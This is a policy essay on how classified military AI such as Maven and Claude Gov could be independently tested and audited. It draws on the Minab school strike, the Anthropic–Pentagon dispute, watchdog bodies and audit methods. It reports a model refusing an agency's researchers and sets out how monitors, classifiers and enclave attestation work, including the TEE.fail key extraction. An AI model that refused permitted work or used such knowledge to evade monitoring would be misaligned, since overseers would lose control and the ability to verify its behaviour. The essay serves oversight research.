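The school in the Iranian town of Minab shows how this can spoil a test. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's inquiry, published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. The two systems were not necessarily separated for secrecy. Still, a tester who checked Maven's output against the main database would have marked it correct for showing the site as a military facility.

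When test data is classified, outsiders can't check its quality. The 18th Airborne Corps used classified operational data when it compared Maven with human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Real data made the test more relevant to combat, but an independent statistician can't look for mislabelled pictures or find out whether someone left out the hard ones.

### Missing results and records

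The Pentagon testing office's reports are gone from its website, so the public can't compare one year's findings with the next. Two Democratic lawmakers objected that publishing serious faults helps ensure someone fixes them, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

Officials also have trouble using one another's results. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which offices that were supposed to accept another office's security review often repeated it in full. Accuracy tests would probably be even harder to share, because each office may use its own classified images and its own definition of a correct answer.

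Trade secrets and contracts can keep information from the government itself. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors don't give it the right to. If analysts using the launcher tool corrected 10,000 wrong boxes in a year, those corrections would be excellent training data for the next version, but the Army might have paid for the tool without getting the right to use them.

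The most serious gap may be in the records of combat use. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications during the war with Iran were correct. As outsiders, they can't be sure what records the programme holds, but no such figure is public. A useful log would record each recommendation, the data behind it, what the analyst saw, how long she looked and what she decided. Someone would later have to add what the object turned out to be. American forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days. With good logs, reviewers could check a random sample of about 1,000 and estimate the share of misidentified targets to within about three percentage points.

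### What the developer and the government each know

When a commercial model runs on a classified network, the developer that trained it can't see what soldiers and analysts ask it. The government can see the questions and answers but usually knows little about the training.

A court case has made unusually clear what Anthropic can see and control in Claude Gov, a special version of Claude that the Pentagon began using in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or change an answer. The company's usage rules are contractual promises that it has no technical means of enforcing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other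 "black box" model.

Suppose Claude summarizes intercepted messages for an intelligence agency and keeps leaving out those in one dialect. The agency might notice the omissions without knowing whether the training data contained any of that dialect. Anthropic could check the training data, but it would not know about the problem unless the agency reported it. An evaluator would need information from both.

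Company staff with security clearances can see some of what secrecy hides from outsiders. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and some Palantir employees with high-level clearances work at the Tampa headquarters of US Central Command (Centcom), which directed the war with Iran. But the Palantir employees are there to keep the software running, and no public account lists measuring its accuracy among their duties.

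### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

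Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's limits on using Claude for weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to surveillance partly because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing laws did not anticipate. He said the limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, not from doubts about the department's military expertise, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

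The department argued that the law already limits what it may do and that a private company should not add limits of its own. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, later argued in court that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter an important tool creates a risk even if it means no harm, because a commander who depends on Claude during an attack needs to know that it won't refuse.

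Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company's products from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to stop doing business with it. He made formal determinations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

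On 27 August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that Hegseth had no valid grounds under the first law, and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic kept a secret way into Claude after delivery. The judge also noted that the department had kept negotiating with the company it called a threat, and was discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

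The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that this law does not require malicious intent, and the dissenting judge disagreed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. The California court had given the refusals little weight because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

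The two rulings can be reconciled on intent, because the laws are worded differently, but they conflict over motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found that the designation followed from failed contract talks and had "no causal connection" to Anthropic's public statements. The law firm criticizes the ruling and asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would now also count as a supply-chain risk.

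The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former senior officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, who had signed Directive 505. They argued in a filing that the Pentagon made its decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. No later ruling is confirmed, so the designation under the second law remains in force.

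Each side relied on a claim about Claude's behaviour that a tester could have examined. Anthropic based its view that the model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons on its own training and testing. The department feared that Claude might refuse an order in battle, which could have been tested with several thousand realistic orders. Whether anyone ran such a test is unconfirmed. Testing could have shown how well founded each side's practical worry was, though not who should set limits on surveillance. Kane and Chaudhry think it problematic for a company to make such policy, but they add that the department's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge.

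### Control and monitoring after the dispute

Vincent reported in September that Michael now says the Pentagon's mistake was depending on a single model, whoever made it. The department has since spread its classified work among other suppliers. Hegseth's January strategy requires an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, but that clause doesn't settle what a company may observe. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Google, xAI or the other new suppliers can see prompts, risk scores or error reports from classified networks, or who keeps the logs. An evaluator would have to ask these questions about each contract.

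NSPM-11 extended the government's position to all vendors. Crowell & Moring quotes its requirement that agencies use contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. In his half of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, former NSA chief responsible AI officer Vinh Nguyen reads the rule as a ban on changes made without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a pattern of acting against its policies.

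This rule helps testers, because a test of the launcher tool would no longer describe the tool in use if the vendor could quietly replace the model behind it. But a vendor that can't change a model may also be unable to learn how it fails. It is also unclear how the rule applies to refusals that a developer trained into a model before delivery. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits on AI in national security, because the memorandum leaves open whether companies, officials, courts or lawmakers decide what counts as an acceptable use. Kane and Chaudhry worry more about the buyers' incentives, because the department now has a reason to prefer vendors that impose fewer limits, while it can't independently check what any of them deliver.

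### What the Minab inquiry needs

On 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by about 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018.

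The Pentagon has published no findings. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reported that a preliminary inquiry had concluded by March that American forces were responsible and that Centcom officers had worked out the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A formal investigation into how the mistake happened then began. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months and had found a series of failures, including old intelligence, a rushed schedule and too much reliance on Maven. Publicly, the Pentagon says only that the investigation continues, and the United States has not accepted responsibility. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the mission's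 report as non-binding.

"Too much reliance on AI" could describe several different events, and an inquiry would need a different record to check each one:

| How AI might have contributed | Record needed | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| An image model mislabelled the school | The pictures and the labels that the model gave them | Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence does not point to a distinct AI error |
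| Maven recommended the site because of an old database entry | The entry, its date, the ranking and what appeared on the screen | The site went into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and became a recommended first-day target |
| Staff skipped checks that they thought Maven had made | Training material, messages and the time spent on the entry | Officials say some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information |
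| A language model left out a warning | The source reports, the prompt and the answer | It is unconfirmed whether a language model handled this entry |

The inquiry planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike, according to NHPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Interviews can establish what staff expected of Maven, but months later people may not remember what was on a screen for a few seconds. Investigators could also rerun the case by giving the old database entry to officers working without Maven, and then giving Maven a corrected entry. If the officers still chose the school, the database error would have been enough to put it on the list.

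Even then, Maven might have mattered by making the work faster. Staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before this attack they did much of that work in several minutes. An officer with an hour to spare might have opened a recent satellite picture. But the haste also came from the order for an overwhelming first assault, and people ignored other safeguards. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said officials had disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have raised the alarm.

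Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows a fault in its software. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that, after the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the earlier version did not make the checks some staff expected, though only its specification and logs could confirm that. Kane and Chaudhry write that Centcom used Claude through Maven to generate and rank the first day's targets. If Claude handled the Minab entry, Anthropic could not have seen it.

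Outside investigators have much less information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July reporters still could not establish how many munitions had hit the school or compile a full list of the dead, partly because the Pentagon had not provided enough information and partly because Iran's government had politicised the attack. The Pentagon gave its inquiry to a general outside Centcom, which helps its independence. But according to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that he submitted a first version in April and that Centcom, which carried out the strike, has held it since.

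In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No release has been confirmed since. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not start while officials describe the investigation as ongoing.

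### What has to stay secret

Some test results would be dangerous to publish. If testers find that a certain net hides launchers from the tool, publishing that finding would let an enemy know which net to buy. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software can push the maker to repair it, and attackers then have little use for the information. Many faults in AI models can't be fully repaired, so an enemy could exploit a published one for years. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that adversaries can piece together a secret from several items that each look harmless.

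Wallin also sees a problem with over-classification, because the information may not reach the allies and units that need it. He thinks most information is not sensitive enough for a wrong classification to do much harm. Working attacks on the launcher tool should stay secret, as should the test pictures and the sensor details. An enemy would gain little from knowing who tested the tool, which version they used, how many pictures they showed it, or whether they compared it with analysts. The same is true of contract terms on who may see the logs, unless those terms reveal where the system runs.

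It is harder to decide whether overall error rates should be secret. A high rate could encourage an enemy to build more decoys, but he couldn't learn from it what they should look like. Maven's 2024 score of 60 per cent is already public, and an enemy couldn't work out how to fool the system from that figure alone. Rates for particular conditions, such as snow or darkness, would help him more and should usually stay classified.

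Much of the Minab report could probably be divided the same way. The place, the weapon and the deaths are already public. The Pentagon could state when someone last checked the database entry, whether Maven showed a warning and how long staff spent on the target. An enemy might learn something about the speed of American targeting, but officials have boasted about that speed in public. The names of analysts and the sources of other intelligence on the compound could stay secret.

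## How outsiders have examined classified systems

Government auditors routinely split reports into public and secret parts, as the Pentagon could do with its Minab findings. Several bodies have a legal right to access secret programmes and publish some of what they find. Their published work deals mostly with security, staffing and legal compliance, and much less with how often an AI tool is wrong.

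### Inspectors general

An inspector general is a watchdog who works inside a department but reports to both its head and Congress. The president appoints the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence community as a whole, and the Senate confirms them.

The Pentagon's inspector general first planned to look for gaps in how the department governed, protected and owned its AI data (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data*, 2020). The auditors found no department-wide framework to audit against, so they instead examined progress towards one and computer security. The organisations they visited could not agree on which projects counted as AI.

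The auditors found security weaknesses at all four military organisations and both contractors they visited. Two of the four organisations did not enforce strong passwords, and two did not check their networks for malicious activity. One contractor did not scan for viruses. The public version has some words blacked out, so readers learn that three of the organisations lacked certain physical safeguards but not which ones. Eight of the 34 recommendations were unresolved at publication, including five addressed to the Navy.

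The audit was useful because an enemy could have used those weaknesses to steal or corrupt training images, but the auditors did not measure whether any tool worked. A 2022 evaluation of Project Maven also focused on management. Officials had monitored its contracts successfully but had not documented how, according to MeriTalk's *DoD IG*. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon AI office's founding policy documents were still drafts that June, which left the office's responsibilities unclear to the rest of the department.

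A more recent audit examined Advana, the department-wide data platform that the AI office runs. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* reports that the office had connected 78 of 387 source systems without data-sharing agreements and lacked checks that incoming data was accurate and complete. The Minab strike showed how outdated data can harm targeting, though no public evidence links Advana to that strike. The AI office accepted only two of the audit's 12 recommendations. An inspector general can ask for further answers and tell Congress, but can't order the office to comply.

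The most relevant review is classified. A notice from the DoD Office of Inspector General lists a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven, dated 10 February 2026, 18 days before the Minab strike. The public knows the title and date, but not whether the evaluators tested any models or warned about old data.

Another evaluation concerned the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence, its work of intercepting communications. The Pentagon's inspector general announced it in August 2020, dropped it in July 2021 and restarted it a month later with the NSA's inspector general, Inside Defense reported. The Pentagon inspector general's office said it would assess whether the NSA was following Pentagon and intelligence community guidance on AI. No published result is known.

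Congress influences what these auditors look for, and in the intelligence authorisation act for 2023 it asked about agencies' progress in adopting AI. The intelligence community's inspector general finished an audit of ODNI in December 2024 and found that its offices were developing and buying AI but faced some barriers to adopting it faster. According to the inspector general's *Semiannual Report* (2025), the audit produced no recommendations, and a classified annex may contain further details. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) assessed that department against the same law. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General made five recommendations to help the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration comply with it.

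The auditors were checking progress in adopting AI, so an agency could do well in such an audit while using a summarising tool that leaves out important messages. Their work still had some influence. The intelligence community's inspector general says his office's earlier discussions with Congress led to several AI provisions in the 2026 intelligence act.

The law also entitles the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community to "direct access" to the information he needs, whatever its classification or compartment, but his staff can't retrieve most records outside ODNI themselves. His office's *Semiannual Report* (2026) says they must often request records from units closely associated with, or even led by, the people under investigation. This gives those people a chance to hide evidence. The office reported substantial delays between October 2025 and March 2026. None of the current projects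 it named was specifically about AI, though a "sensitive inspection" could cover it.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. The Pentagon office kept working, and its Maven evaluation came a year after the dismissals, but an inspector general who finds a serious fault in a favoured targeting system now has more reason to fear dismissal. The defence secretary can also stop an audit to protect operational plans or intelligence, but must inform Congress.

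### Congressional auditors

The president can't dismiss GAO's auditors, because GAO belongs to Congress. The comptroller general, who leads it, serves a single 15-year term. GAO has its own science and technology staff and published a framework for auditing AI in 2021.

On 14 October 2026 GAO reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Officials from six projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. If nobody monitored the launcher tool, the Army might not notice that a retrained version had started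 marking more lorries.

Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across the department, and some were at an early stage. GAO also relied on officials' answers rather than testing the tools itself. But officials have little reason to invent shortcomings in their own projects, so their admissions are credible.

GAO also examined the department's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help. The division had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned efforts remained incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.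 GAO asked Congress to make the department carry out some earlier recommendations, according to UA.News' *GAO*. GAO noted that, as of September 2025, the department had sent no additional information on one of its older recommendations, about the AI workforce.

GAO has weaker rights when it examines intelligence agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* explains that the comptroller general can't compel them to disclose intelligence information. The CIA has generally refused to cooperate, while the Pentagon's intelligence agencies have historically been more forthcoming. In 2011 the director of national intelligence told agencies to cooperate with GAO where they could, but largely kept GAO from reviewing core intelligence work.

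The budget that funds a programme can also determine whether GAO can review it. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) reported that Justice Department lawyers had blocked a GAO review of FBI counterterrorism work. The lawyers argued that most of the posts involved came under the national intelligence budget, although GAO had reviewed such programmes before 2004. If that argument holds, an agency could make the launcher tool harder to audit by paying for it from the intelligence budget.

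GAO's relations with the rest of the executive branch have also worsened. Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general, said that the White House budget office no longer met with his staff as it used to, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. Earlier administrations had caused delays too. Lawmakers still want GAO to examine intelligence and AI. In March 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a request for GAO to study how extremists' use of AI had changed the work of intelligence agencies, but the request did not cover how well the agencies' own tools perform.

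### The privacy board

In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as an independent, nonpartisan board of experts that reviews US counterterrorism work. The president appoints its five members from both parties, with the Senate's consent. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, leaving the board without a quorum.

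Felten and another of the three sued. The district court found their removals unlawful and ordered the board to restore them (Midpage, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States*). The government appealed, and the appeals court paused the case while the Supreme Court considered the president's power to dismiss members of another commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The appeals court heard arguments in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). No ruling is known. Also in November, James warned that the case could affect other agencies (Brennan Center, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

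The board's staff have continued to publish, and in spring 2026 they reported on Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. FBI searches for Americans in that material fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, with 98.5 per cent compliance with the latest rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). That account comes from a supporter of the law, but its figures show that reviewers can publish a compliance rate without revealing whom an agency watches.

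The staff also described an FBI menu that let agents filter search results by participant. Officials did not at first count each use of the filter as a separate search, but the Justice Department later decided that they should. Reviewers who counted only the original searches would have missed the filter's use. An auditor of a summarising tool could make the same mistake by examining the analyst's first question but not the model's later database searches.

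### Foreign oversight bodies with technologists

Technical staff can find such details by examining the software themselves. Four foreign bodies employ or consult technologists with security clearances:

| Body | Who chooses its members | Technical help | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister appoints a serving or former senior judge | An expert Technology Advisory Panel | Agencies must provide documents, information and help with their systems |
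| The Dutch review committee, CTIVD | The government, from candidates nominated by parliament | Its own IT specialists | Direct access to the two intelligence services' systems |
| Norway's EOS Committee | Parliament elects seven members | A technology unit | The services' records and systems, with a special procedure for the most sensitive material |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | The government, after the prime minister consults other party leaders | Its own technical staff | All relevant information except cabinet secrets |

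In 2019 Britain's commissioner investigated a computer system in which MI5 kept intercepted data. MI5 could not show that it had properly controlled who copied the data or when staff deleted it. The home secretary gave Parliament only a short statement, and much of the detail emerged through a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty. An auditor of the launcher tool would also need to trace the copying and deletion of training pictures, because extra copies give an enemy more chances to steal them.

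The Dutch committee has examined automated analysis software more directly, in a review published in 2022 of commercial tools that search social media, leaked data and other open sources. It found that the law did not provide an adequate basis for some of these tools. Since July 2024 a temporary law has let the committee stop certain operations, a power that American inspectors general and GAO do not have.

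Norway's committee reported in 2019 that the police security service had unlawfully collected information on airline passengers. It also continuously checks the military intelligence service's bulk collection of cross-border communications, and can ask a court to stop unlawful collection. In Canada, NSIRA found that the domestic intelligence service was applying the rules on large datasets in a way that was inconsistent with the law, and published a redacted report. NSIRA has the widest remit of the four because it can review national security work in any federal department.

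These reviews show that a democracy can give technically skilled outsiders access to very secret systems. The reviewing bodies mostly establish whether an agency was allowed to collect or search data, since that is their main job. It is unconfirmed whether any of the four has published an error rate for an intelligence agency's AI tool.

### Joint testing on classified ground

A company and an agency can also test a model together without telling each other everything. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, knows which details would help someone build a bomb. Anthropic needs to recognise dangerous conversations with Claude, but the agency can't give it a list of nuclear secrets.

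NNSA specialists began testing Claude in a classified environment in 2024. They then gave Anthropic warning signs they could safely share. Anthropic used these to write artificial conversations and build a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons-related test prompts without flagging any harmless ones, and that it was already in use on Claude's traffic.

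The test is evidence that the classifier recognises prompts like those it was tested on. Outsiders have to trust that the warning signs cover the real dangers and that the artificial prompts resemble what a bomb-maker would ask. A perfect score on harmless prompts is also weaker evidence if there were few of them. If there were 150, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 2 per cent, or about 20,000 in every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

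Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has also objected that if Claude never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any does not show that the testers asked the right questions. The exercise also examined the danger of Claude helping the wrong person, not the accuracy of its work for an intelligence analyst. But Army testers could borrow the method. They could tell the launcher tool's vendor that the tool confuses high-sided lorries with launchers, withhold the secret pictures, and use them to check the repaired version.

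The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models from several companies, partly in classified settings. Since 2024 it has worked with a task force that includes specialists from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA. Companies take part by agreement, and the centre can't block a release. It has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models, so outside experts can criticise its methods there. When a test is classified, they may learn only that it took place, and must trust the centre's choice of questions and its scoring. In July 2026 NIST also launched an evaluation platform with exclusive test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

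The White House began discussing a classified review of AI models with AI companies in summer 2026, after an executive order in June. A developer can give the government a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Government testers would score it on a secret benchmark. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that participation is voluntary and that the framework apparently excludes open models, which anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft.

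The administration did not publish the framework or announce when testing would start. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how a company could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer with a secret annex if necessary.

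Keeping the questions secret makes sense, because a good hacking test could help hackers improve their own models. But customers would not know what counted as a pass. A high score would also mean the model is good at hacking, which could be a reason to restrict it. An Army unit choosing a model to summarise reports would learn almost nothing from the score about how accurate its summaries are.

### Running an auditor's code on secret data

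A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read it. It could let an auditor calculate the launcher tool's error rate without seeing any pictures:

1. The auditor writes a program that compares the tool's boxes with the correct answers, and the Army checks that the program will output only the error rate.
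2. The chip loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it. The auditor and the Army both check the fingerprint, which would change if anyone had altered the code.
3. The Army then releases the key to its encrypted pictures and records. The program runs inside the enclave and sends out only the result.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The pilot aimed to let the institute test a model without seeing its inner workings and without showing Anthropic the test questions. The partners used publicly available stand-ins, so the pilot showed that the method could run, but not that an intelligence agency could safely use it on secret data. The method is not known to have been used on a classified targeting system.

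If the chip works as promised, the signed fingerprint proves which program ran. The program can also record fingerprints of the model and the data. The auditor still has to trust that the Army supplied the model now in the field, included the difficult pictures and labelled them correctly.

The Army also has to limit the auditor's questions. Suppose the program reports 6,600 wrong boxes among 10,000. If the auditor runs it again without one particular box and gets 6,599, she knows that box was wrong. With enough such questions, she could reconstruct much of the record. The Army could allow only a few calculations or round the answers.

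An attacker can also compromise the chip itself. In October 2025 researchers, including some from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, described an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted the keys that Intel chips use to prove what code is running. Someone with those keys could forge the proof. On AMD chips they extracted other secrets, such as signing keys held inside a protected virtual machine. These weaknesses are serious for an audit of the Army on the Army's own computers, because the Army has physical access to them. The auditor would need to guard the hardware or use a computer that neither side controls alone.

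## What independent assurance would require

An auditor who runs her own program on the Army's secret pictures still relies on the Army's goodwill. She would depend on it much less if seven conditions held:

1. Nobody who builds, buys or uses the tool can appoint her or cut her budget.
2. She serves a fixed term, and nobody can dismiss her early without first giving the legislature a reason.
3. She can examine the version in use, its data and its logs, and can interview operators whom she chooses herself.
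4. Her team includes people who can attack a model and people who have done the analysts' job.
5. She learns of every change to the model before users receive it, and may test the new version.
6. If she reports a serious fault, use stops until a named official accepts the risk in writing and explains why.
7. Her full report goes to someone outside the tested organisation, and nobody inside it can edit the text first.

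Outsiders can check most of these requirements from documents, such as the law that created her post, the budget, and the dates on which testers and users received each version. Competence needs a practical test. For example, the Army could plant ten faults in a copy of the launcher tool and count how many the team finds.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes. Their clearest evidence is that environmental auditors in a two-year randomised trial reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. Car owners who can choose their own emissions inspector also tend to choose a lenient one. Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may work no better than a self-audit if the audited organisation picks and pays the auditor, sets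 the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards.

The Pentagon has a milder version of this problem. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, major weapons programmes pay for their own legally required operational tests. The programme manager doesn't choose the government testers, so they face less pressure than testers at a car-testing station. But the manager still has a reason to want fewer trials, because each one leaves less money for the weapon. A central test fund would remove that reason.

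Long service protects auditors from dismissal but can make them too friendly with the people they inspect. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Forced rotation has had mixed results, because newcomers need time to learn how a complicated organisation works. A reasonable compromise would be to protect evaluators' jobs and move them between programmes every few years.

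Commercial auditors need further rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company and that no single client should provide too much of an audit firm's income. Other professions often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent. Recent employees of the company could still help with narrow technical tasks, since few people have the necessary skills. The shortage is worse for classified systems, because the work also requires a security clearance.

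### What the auditor needs to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. For an auditor of the launcher tool, they would mean the following:

- With black-box access, she submits pictures and sees which boxes the tool draws.
- With grey-box access, she also sees some internal information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each label.
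- With white-box access, she can examine the model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training, and can retrain the model herself.
- With outside-the-box access, she gets material about the tool, such as its training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

An auditor with only black-box access can't try every possible picture, so her results depend on which ones she thinks to try. If the model misses launchers under one type of net, she will find out only by submitting a picture of a launcher under that net. With white-box access, she can calculate which small changes to a picture would most alter the model's answer, and search for weaknesses systematically.

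Casper and colleagues give another reason for deeper access. Queries alone don't show whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter around it. The difference matters if another unit runs the same model without the filter.

Documents can't fully replace black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit because it gives direct evidence of how a particular system behaves. An auditor who only wants to know how many of the tool's boxes are wrong on one district's roads can find out by querying it with realistic pictures. She needs more than black-box testing to learn how an enemy might fool the tool or why it fails in snow.

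Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement that would suit secret systems, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. She could then use all the white-box attacks in their survey without the vendor having to hand over its product.

The auditor should choose her own logs and witnesses. According to a study cited by Raji and colleagues, audits by the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Advance notice can also distort results. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. Analysts who know that an auditor is watching will probably spend longer checking each of the AI system's outputs, so she should also sample logs from before anyone knew about the audit.

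### Grades of audit

A short audit can be useful if its readers know how little it covers. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build frontier models. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between written policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
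| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, test logs and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in areas she did not sample, and long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
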